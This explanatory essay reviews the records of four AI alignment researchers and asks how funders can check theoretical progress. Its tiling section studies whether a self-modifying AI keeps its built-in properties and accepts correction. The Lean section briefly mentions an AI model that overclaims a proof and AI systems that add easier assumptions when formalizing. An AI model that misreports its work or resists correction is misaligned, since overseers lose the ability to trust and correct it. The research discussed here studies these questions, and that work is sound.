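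Byrnes wrote that he had done what he planned, which is mostly fair, since he did turn from neuroscience to alignment. But a year earlier he had written that he would probably start the year with bigger-picture thinking, and in the review he described the same plan more ambitiously, as trying to solve the technical alignment problem.

The missing paper was a small part of the plan, but it mattered because it was the only item that would have sent Byrnes's neuroscience to a journal's referees. He did post the 200-page edition of his series on a preprint server, because people had told him they couldn't cite blog posts. Preprint servers don't referee papers, so this made the work easier to cite but didn't provide an outside check.

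Byrnes said the year had been hard, comparing his 2024 research to zipping down a street and his 2025 research to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscientists have already done many experiments he can draw on, and their questions certainly have answers, while the alignment problem for brain-like AGI might have no solution. For morale, he kept a "pretty long" list of things he had learned since 2024, but he did not include it in the review.

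In 2025 Byrnes also published an important correction to a 2024 post about why people like and admire each other, which had itself replaced a flawed earlier post. After his coworker Seth Herd found a critical mistake in a draft about social drives, Byrnes rethought and rewrote the whole draft. These corrections are a good sign about how he works, but they also show that the theory was still changing in ways an outsider would need to follow.

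For 2026, Byrnes planned to solve the alignment problem for brain-like AGI, prove it has no solution, or at least make progress towards either. He said this would include pseudocode (a plain outline of a program) for reward functions and training environments. His immediate questions were what an AGI with something like human social instincts would do, and whether an AI system's desires would stay good as it learned new concepts. If he keeps to his usual timing, he will report on this work in December 2026.

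### What a neuroscientist could test

Experts already disagree about the theory's broadest claim, that the cortex starts from scratch. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, endorsed it in an interview, and George Ellis and Mark Solms drew a similar boundary in a 2017 book. Byrnes lists Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among likely opponents, since they think evolution gave the cortex specialised abilities. He sorted many of these people into camps himself from their published views, so they were not judging his version of the theory.

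Byrnes's claims about social instincts are easier to test one at a time. If compassion depends on particular cells in the hypothalamus, for example, researchers should be able to find them and see what activates them. He has suggested an experiment for part of his theory of laughter. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny groups of cells with different functions, and nobody has measured most of them. He hopes connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, will soon supply much more data.

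Byrnes did not report in either review that anyone had run such an experiment or that a journal had examined his hypotheses. He does get comments on drafts from several people, including Adam Marblestone, who has published on neuroscience. As with Kosoy's draft, readers see the finished text but not the comments.

The 2024 review did attract a published assessment, from a LessWrong reviewer who works on the learning-theoretic agenda. The reviewer doubted that Byrnes would find a description of human values that engineers could write into an AI system, but thought that linking brain science with the theory of agents could still be very useful. For instance, an AI system might need a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power to infer what a person wants. The assessment is an informed opinion about whether the programme would help with alignment, but it gives little information about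 whether Byrnes is right about the hypothalamus.

### When an agent has reason to trust its successor

Abram Demski wants to know when an AI system that gains the ability to rewrite its own code would choose to keep the good properties its engineers gave it. For example, engineers might build in a rule against harming people. If the system would rather not have that rule, they can only try to keep it away from the code.

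In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent with those properties trust the later ones, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. If the first agent is a person and the second an AI system, the question is when people can justifiably trust AI. If the roles are reversed, the question is whether an AI system would let people correct it.

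Earlier theorists studied agents that act only on proofs. Before such an agent builds a successor, it must establish that whatever the successor proves will be true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why this is difficult even when the successor reasons the same way. By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" only for claims it can already prove. The agent therefore can't approve all its future proofs in advance. One workaround is to let the successor think but not act, for example by limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

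The researcher Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent able to change itself in any way at any time could still choose not to. Demski and colleagues looked for a similar result for updateless decision theory (UDT), believing that nobody had published one.

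An agent that follows UDT does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, half of $100 minus half of $10. But once an ordinary agent sees heads, it has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. Before the toss, it therefore doesn't trust its later self to pay, and would rewrite itself to do so if it could. A UDT agent pays on heads, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

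The main condition in the paper is called Policy Fairness. A policy π specifies what the agent does after each possible observation, and may include rewriting itself. The effective policy, eff(π), leads to the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. For example, a robot might use a soldering iron to change its circuits so that it will press a green button later. The equivalent robot only pretends to solder, and then presses the green button anyway. Fairness requires the two to do equally well:

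If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | π₁] = E[u | π₂]

Here E[u | π] is the utility the agent expects if it follows π. The condition would fail if, for example, someone punished agents for being written in a particular programming language.

Demski and colleagues use a two-button game to compare two versions of UDT. An agent presses red or green, someone erases its memory of the press, and it chooses again, knowing this is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise.

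UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once, so it picks green both times. By Policy Fairness, it would also earn $10 by pressing green and rewiring itself to press green again, so it has no reason to do so. The first theorem generalises this to any policy with self-modification, which does only as well as its effective policy, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying" because the agent decides everything in one calculation, so it has no separate later decision to trust. A realistic agent must trust decisions it can't predict in detail, as a person can trust a chess program to win without knowing its moves.

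UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but it can go wrong in the button game. If the agent assigns probability q to its other press being red, it expects $5q from red and $10(1 − q) from green, so it presses red if q is above two-thirds. At 80%, for example, red is worth $4 and green only $2. Because the agent doesn't trust itself to press green the second time, it would gladly press green and rewire itself to do so again, which is worth $10.

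The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming "Policy Coordination". Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent's trust follows directly from what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good. They later replace this with more detailed assumptions about how the agent reasons.

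*Understanding Trust* describes its results as sketches that are a long way from practical advice. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses one of the unrealistic parts. It argues that the third theorem requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every consequence of one's beliefs without working it out, and it substitutes an agent whose mistakes shrink on average as it learns. The paper builds on the theorem and accepts most of its structure, so it is better evidence that the work is usable than that the original assumptions are right.

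### Demski's money and his list

Demski worked at MIRI from 2017 until 2024, when it closed his team. He knew of nobody else from the earlier tiling research who was still working on it. Around the time he lost his job, he applied to SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF gave him a $10,000 Speculation Grant but turned down the main application, and the Long-Term Future Fund had not given a definite answer when he wrote his proposal. Supporters on Patreon, a subscription website, were giving him about $2,000 a month.

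Demski's Manifund proposal, also called *Understanding Trust*, asked for $144,000 for 2025, made up of $124,800 in salary, at 60% of the $100 an hour he thought he could earn elsewhere, and $19,200 for health insurance. He posted it about six months after finding a private donor, having paid for legal advice in the meantime, mainly so that the donor could send him an expected $100,000 through Manifund.

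By then Demski had already done the mentoring described in the proposal. The page therefore presents an earlier plan under a note about what had happened since, and other donors first saw the plan when part of it was over. *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations*, a public notice from April 2025, gives some separate support for the dates. In it, Demski named four students he had worked with since mid-January and invited others to hear what they had learned.

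In January 2026 Demski posted an update, which he said he wrote mainly because Manifund had "nudged" him.

| Planned for 2025 | What Demski later reported |
|---|---|
| Mentor four people for three months through AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers | Done, with weekly meetings continuing afterwards |
| Give weekly talks to perhaps 5 to 10 others | A few others attended |
| Probably mentor one or two students through MATS | Not accepted for 2025; due to mentor in summer 2026 |
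| Write essays and perhaps an academic paper | Two papers, and a blog post every day in November |
| Have mentees write about the joint research | Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport became coauthors of a paper |
| Record the lectures and post them | Recorded most meetings; two videos online by January 2026 |
| Turn the transcripts into a series of essays | Not mentioned |
| 75% chance of spending at least 60% of his time on tiling | No breakdown of his time |
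| 75% chance of spending at least 30% of his time on language models | No breakdown; wrote up his main ideas in January 2026 |

The mentoring went almost exactly as planned, but the videos fell well short of the plan. Demski dislikes listening to himself talk, so he found it hard to edit the recordings or check other people's edits. He finally began posting them with minimal AI editing and said more would follow very soon.

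The joint paper is only partly a 2025 result, since Demski had drafted it in 2024. He called it both an input and an output of the mentoring project. The newer paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the idea that only certain actions change the agent and that those actions always work. It lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Demski considered this an incremental improvement.

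He published both papers through ILIAD, an alignment conference with its own journal. The journal's editors use a sensible standard for a small field. According to a reply under Gietelink Oldenziel's *Proceedings of ILIAD*, they ask whether at least a few researchers would find a paper significantly more useful than what already exists.

By the time of the update, donors had funded Demski's work for 2025 and 2026, and he invited contributions for 2027. He had promised in the proposal to return part of the money if he took another job during the grant. MATS's *Abram Demski* profile lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE. If that work is paid and overlaps with the grant, a donor could ask whether the promise applies.

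### Planned items and general hopes

Byrnes mentioned his journal paper in half a sentence, but a reader could look for it a year later and notice that he no longer mentioned it. His main aim for 2026 can't be checked this way, because almost any year of serious work could count as progress towards solving a problem or proving it unsolvable.

Demski's proposal also mixes results that readers can check with ones they can't. They can count the mentees and the videos. But he believed he was "close to a solution" to the problem of combining UDT with logical uncertainty, which is an agent's uncertainty about conclusions it hasn't yet had time to reach. He did not say in the update whether he had found one, so he may have failed, be nearly finished or have put the problem aside. His forecasts about his own time look precise, but nobody else can check them without a record of his hours.

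Most of the items outsiders can check concern activity. They can infer very little about whether the theory of trust is sound from the fact that there are two videos instead of a full series. An item is more useful if it specifies a result that others can examine, such as a tiling theorem that doesn't assume the agent's decisions are already good. Byrnes's pseudocode would also qualify. Critics can ask why if he doesn't publish a reward function in December 2026, and once they have one, they can look for ways a clever agent would exploit it.

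## What the four records can and cannot tell a funder

A funder deciding whether to renew a grant can check whether the researcher produced the promised theorem, paper or pseudocode. But Wentworth, Kosoy, Byrnes and Demski promised different kinds of things, and outsiders have examined some of their work much more closely than the rest.

| Researcher | Years running | Known funding | Dated milestones | Outside checks, and the question each answered |
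|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | About 7, from his first reported grant in 2019 | About $753,000 in reported grants and recommendations | Several; he missed the first, due in mid-2022 | Two reviews in 2023: correct and important. Alfred and Jeremy: correct. A reader's check of the 2026 proof: correct |
| Kosoy | 8, from her 2018 essay | $200,000 in LTFF grants, a $140,000 SFF recommendation for CORAL, and unknown sums from others | None with dates | Conference referees: correct, and important to learning theorists. Aryal and colleagues: useful, but only on very small problems |
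| Byrnes | About 7, the first two as a hobby | Steady, but the sums are not public | A journal paper for spring 2025, which he did not mention again | A LessWrong review: an opinion on whether the work is useful |
| Demski | About 2 on his own, after 7 at MIRI | $144,000 requested for 2025; donors funded 2025 and 2026 | A list for 2025, mostly of activities | The editors of ILIAD's journal: important. A later paper on his third theorem: correct, in part |

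Outsiders have mostly checked whether results are correct. Nobody has yet shown that any of the four programmes would make a real AI system safer. Byrnes has the fewest checks, partly because his claims are about the brain, so a mathematician can't settle them with a week's work.

Even the outside checks come from a small group of researchers. Paul Rapoport, who mentored the 14 other people behind the infra-Bayesian agents, is also one of Demski's coauthors. But he has no obvious stake in Kosoy's success, and Aryal and colleagues published their code, so people outside the group can repeat the tests.

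### How much a missed milestone should matter

Suppose a funder has 100 agendas to choose from, and 20 of them will eventually succeed. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented. Good research often runs late, so half of the 20 miss their first milestone. Of the 80 that will fail, 90%, or 72, miss theirs. That makes 82 misses, and only 10 of those agendas go on to succeed. The same calculation in symbols is

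P(success | miss) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.12

Missing the milestone lowers the chance of success from 20% to about 12%. Meeting it would raise the chance to about 56%, because 10 of the 18 agendas that meet it succeed.

If the funder has only progress reports, and all 100 researchers write "on track" whether or not their agendas will succeed, the chance of success stays at 20% for each. If those whose agendas will succeed write it 95% of the time and the others write it 90% of the time, an "on track" report raises the chance only to 21%.

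A project with a 12% chance of success may still be worth funding. The funder should switch if another applicant with an equally valuable idea has a 15% chance, but renew if the best alternative has a 10% chance. If it would have renewed anyway, it gained nothing by paying someone to score the milestone.

The result also depends on how often good agendas miss their deadlines. Wentworth's supporters could argue that 80% of successful theoretical programmes would have missed a deadline like his for the abstraction algorithms. The miss would then lower a 20% chance that his approach is sound only to about 18%. The right figure can't be looked up, but a researcher can estimate how likely a miss would be if the approach were sound, and it is much easier to do this fairly before the deadline than after it.

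Kosoy's theorems are hard to score for another reason. A strong mathematician would probably keep proving regret bounds whether or not they led to safe AI. Each new bound is good evidence of her skill, but much weaker evidence that the agenda will be useful.

### Renewing a grant as a check

Oliver Habryka evaluated renewals for Kosoy and another alignment researcher, Alexander Turner, in the Long-Term Future Fund's grants up to April 2023. The fund was to pay half of Kosoy's salary for two years, and MIRI the other half. Habryka explained his reasons in a few paragraphs, in addition to the one-line entry in the fund's list.

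He had engaged relatively little with Kosoy's central theory and had found nobody who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He relied on positive references and on her contributions to other people's discussions. His best guess was that her work would expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence, but he warned readers not to put much trust in that guess. He had been in much the same position in 2020. The renewal therefore showed that people still thought well of Kosoy but added little information about her results.

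Habryka had engaged more with Turner's work and disagreed with much of it. He had expected Turner's approach to be fruitless, but it kept producing more insight than he predicted. Habryka argued that funders should especially reward work that shows them to be at least partly wrong. He recommended $220,000 for another year, after earlier grants of about $30,000 each.

Turner's renewal was a better test because Habryka had an expectation that the work could prove wrong. A funder who can't read the mathematics could get some of the same benefit by asking a sceptical specialist to write down what they expect from the next two years, then asking them again when the two years are up.

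### The case for patience

Wentworth thinks engineers do best in fields that already have solid theoretical foundations. He argues in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that trial and error usually doesn't work well on its own, because there are too many possibilities to try and engineers need theory to narrow them down. Somebody has to develop that theory before there is a product to test, and doing so can take years.

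In a post-mortem of the field at the end of 2024, he accused much of alignment research of "streetlighting", after the man who searches for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Researchers pick problems where they can make visible progress, which funders can easily reward. A theorist who takes on a harder problem may have nothing to show for a long time, and frequent reviews could push that person back to easier problems.

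Early tests can also mislead. In Alfred and Jeremy's numerical searches, the error of the best deterministic natural latent was never reliably more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. In 2026 a reader reported a larger, carefully constructed system in which the ratio is above 2. The searches had correctly suggested that the ratio has a limit, but the limit is higher than they indicated.

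Of the four records, Kosoy's gives the strongest support for patient funding. Infra-Bayesianism dates from 2020. Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2025, but still without a fast algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one for a special case. A funder who had insisted on a fast algorithm within two years would have stopped paying in 2022.

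In Kosoy and Pathak's version of the problem, the average outcome of an action must satisfy some linear equations that the learner doesn't know, but nature can choose any distribution that satisfies them. The actions and the outcomes each form a ball, which is a solid sphere, possibly in more than three dimensions. The learner's regret after T rounds grows roughly as √T, and the computing time grows only polynomially. They call this "a small step" towards solving alignment.

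The funding records fit Wentworth's complaint less well. His reported grants and recommendations grew between 2019 and 2025, so some funders would pay for unfashionable work. Kosoy's Manifund request raised nothing, but the British funder ARIA and Coefficient Giving, a funder in San Francisco, supported her new paper. Her coauthor, Vinayak Pathak, gives CORAL as his affiliation, so she seems to have found another researcher after all.

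The case for patience can be used to defend bad programmes as well as good ones, because a theory that will never be useful can also take years to develop.

### The case for firmer review

One critic of Wentworth's post-mortem thought theorists were more likely than anyone to search where it is easy to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. The critic compared their work with string theory, whose mathematics physicists admire while they argue about whether to keep funding it. For every simple model that captures a complicated system, there may be many similar ones that miss something essential. Without regular contact with the real system, a theorist can't tell which kind of model they have.

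Another reader replied that a careful modeller usually ends up with a few plausible models, not millions, and can argue with colleagues about which is best. But this reader also thought progress would be hard without testing ideas on existing AI systems.

Wentworth's record somewhat supports the worry about drift. At the end of 2022 he thought theory was ahead of schedule, partly because of a proof he later withdrew. In August 2025, he and David Lorell announced *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Because of a proof that turned out to be wrong, they expected to largely abandon the looser definition of a natural latent and rewrite an earlier paper.

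A funder who knows the grantee may also find it hard to say no, and referees may be close to the work too, as MIRI's were for Wentworth and Kosoy. These people knew the subject well, and an outsider might not have understood the applications. But a funder can ask a supporter of the research programme to explain it and someone else to judge it.

Funders also have reason to be firm because time may be short. A funder who gives two-year grants can make about five decisions before powerful AI arrives if it is ten years away, but only one or two if it is three years away, as Wentworth thought possible at the end of 2024. Waiting for one more progress report could then use up most of the time in which changing course would help.

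Wentworth draws a different conclusion from short timelines. He expects AI systems to take over much of the research, and thinks people will then need a deep understanding of the subject to tell real progress from plausible nonsense. AI systems have also begun to speed up theoretical work. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, improved the main bound in Kosoy and Pathak's paper. A programme that looked too slow in 2024 might therefore be worth reconsidering, though its rivals can use the same tools.

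### Feedback from physics and from other mathematics

Theorists can sometimes find out that they are wrong long before anyone builds an AI system with their ideas. Wentworth gets this feedback by testing his definitions on ordinary physical systems, such as a gas and simulated objects.

Wentworth's tests have exposed real failures, such as the attempts to compute abstractions in the Game of Life. But he usually knows which answer he wants, so he may adjust the definition until it gives that answer. A harder test would use a system whose useful summaries nobody has worked out yet.

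The critic of the post-mortem also pointed out that in 1600 nobody had a correct formal concept of a gas's pressure, temperature or entropy, although modern humans had existed for about 200,000 years. People with essentially the same brains as ours therefore lacked these concepts for about 99.8% of that time. This doesn't contradict Wentworth's theorems, which are about which summaries contain the relevant information, not how soon anyone will discover them. It is a bigger problem for the hope that an AI system will already have the concept an engineer is looking for.

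Kosoy can check whether her theory agrees with older mathematics. If the unknown equations in the problem she studied with Pathak allow only one average reward for each action, individual rewards can still vary but their average is fixed, so preparing for the worst is the same as maximising expected reward. The problem is then a "stochastic linear bandit", and learning theorists already know that no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T in that case. If Kosoy and Pathak had claimed slower growth, they would have known they had made a mistake.

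They also found little room to extend their algorithm. If the possible outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions), choosing the best action is NP-hard even for someone who knows the equations. In another example, choosing the best action is easy once the equations are known, but learning them well enough is still hard. Results like these can help Kosoy avoid hypothesis languages that no agent could use quickly, but they can't show whether a real AI system will meet the theory's assumptions, which matters most for safety.

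Byrnes can compare his ideas with published neuroscience experiments. Demski relies more on imaginary cases, such as the two-button game. Such cases can show that a definition of trust is bad, but not that a real system would fit a good one.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a proof assistant that dates from 2013. A mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows. This reduces the need to check proofs repeatedly by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

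In January 2026 Alfred and Jeremy guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture "in the next year or two". Seven months later, in August, Lorell announced the new proof after spending about a month experimenting with language models that wrote Lean. It shows that the deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic one. The invalid proof had given a factor of about 9, but Lean's kernel had checked every step of the new one.

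Readers then competed to lower the factor, mostly with the help of AI systems. They got it down to 698, 517, 96 and eventually below 7, with Lean proofs at each stage. One reader opened a prediction market on how low it would go by the end of September.

The kernel would have rejected the faulty step in the 2025 proof immediately. It also gives people a way to use AI systems whose arguments they don't trust. Before Lorell's announcement, another reader had spent about two weeks prompting a model that claimed to have a similar proof. The model found and repaired flaws dozens of times while trying to write the argument in Lean, and the reader gave up without knowing how much of the argument was valid.

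But a proof assistant cannot guarantee that the formal theorem means what the mathematician intended, as *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* emphasises. For example, an AI system might add an assumption that makes the problem easier. Lorell's theorem got a good check on this point. A reader had already written a formal version of the conjecture without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to it with a little extra code. The reader also ran a stricter program designed to catch cheating.

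Lean also doesn't make a proof easy to understand. Lorell thought his first version unfit for human readers and didn't write it out in prose. When someone asked why the problem had been so hard, he had no idea, though he hoped a simpler proof would help. This matters because the programme is supposed to improve people's understanding of abstraction. Another person, who had used a lot of computing on the problem, didn't think the theorem was especially important to the agenda.

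Kosoy and Pathak used AI systems but don't describe using a proof assistant. They proved the hardness results and a bound of about T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds, mostly by themselves. Their first algorithm repeats each action for a fixed number of rounds before testing whether the results are surprising. GPT-6 Astra improved the bound to about √T with an algorithm that tests the results after every round and moves on as soon as it has enough data. After a billion rounds, T^(2/3) is a million and √T is about 32,000.

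AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix from the researchers' notes, over many rounds of feedback. A funder might reasonably pay to have those proofs written in Lean. Doing the same for Demski's theorems would be less useful, since readers mainly doubt their assumptions. Lean couldn't check Byrnes's claims about the hypothalamus, because they aren't theorems.

### Rewards for counterexamples

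When Wentworth and Lorell announced their 2025 proof, they could have kept their $500 reward open to anyone who found a mistake in it. That would have cost them little if nobody found one. Alfred and Jeremy found a mistake even without the reward, but they had started their project to get experience with the proofs, and a funder can't count on someone doing that.

AI systems may make such rewards more effective. After Lorell's new proof, one reader wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent must explain at least as much of the connection between the two parts as the stochastic one does. Another reader posted a counterexample from Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.

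In this example, X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of it that is wrong with a fixed probability, say 11%. The stochastic latent reveals X one time in a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing. It explains 1% of the connection between X and Y, and its redundancy error is about 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that explains any of the connection has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, 100 times as large. The ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X more rarely. The first reader agreed that the stronger theorem was false.

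Offering a reward for a refutation works only for precise claims. A reward could have exposed the 2025 mistake, and perhaps Wentworth's earlier error about exponential families, but nobody could have claimed one for refuting his estimate of how complete the core theory was.

### Paying someone to look for mistakes

A paid reviewer can also ask what a vague claim means and whether the theorem matters. Judging by Alfred and Jeremy's check of the 2025 proof, a review might take two people about 60 hours each. At $100 an hour, the rate Demski thought he could earn elsewhere, that would cost $12,000, less than 5% of the sum recommended for Wentworth in 2025.

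Such a review could probably have caught the 2025 error before Wentworth and Lorell planned further work around it. It would also have given donors a better idea in 2022 of how much Wentworth had proved, instead of leaving them to wait for the 2023 reviews. But a review can take much longer if the claims are unclear, as Soares found.

No funder of the four researchers appears to have commissioned and published a technical review of their finished results. The nearest example is Alfred's work with Jeremy. ARIA paid for Alfred's part, but the pair did not describe the work as an audit. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said they were trying to arrange retrospective evaluations by outside groups, especially of grants for training new people. Funders may have commissioned private reviews, but other donors can't learn from those.

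Byrnes could benefit most from a paid review, because he has not reported sending his neuroscience to a journal. A funder could ask two neuroscientists who doubt his theory to choose its most testable claim and say what evidence would refute it. The reviewers would need to know the hypothalamus well but wouldn't need an opinion about AI.

### Milestones that somebody else can score

A milestone commits the researcher to a result in advance, whereas a reviewer can judge only work that already exists. A good milestone takes perhaps a day to write and another to score. The researcher and the funder would agree on the result, the date and who will decide whether it was met, and the researcher would also give a probability of meeting it.

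Kosoy and Pathak have suggested a suitable open question, which is whether their methods can produce fast algorithms for the larger class of problems that Appel and Kosoy studied. Kosoy could choose one part of that class and set a deadline, and a learning theorist with no connection to CORAL could judge whether she had succeeded. A similar arrangement would have required Wentworth to say in 2021 which theorems would complete his core theory.

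Researchers might respond by promising only what they have nearly finished. Successful and failing agendas would then both meet their milestones, and the funder couldn't use the milestones to tell them apart. The person scoring the work could guard against this by choosing from a list of problems that the researcher considers both important and uncertain.

Testing usefulness costs more, because somebody would first have to build Wentworth's fluid simulator or write one of Byrnes's reward functions. Wentworth and Lorell learned little when their image editor failed, so before paying for such a test, a funder should ask what a failure would show.
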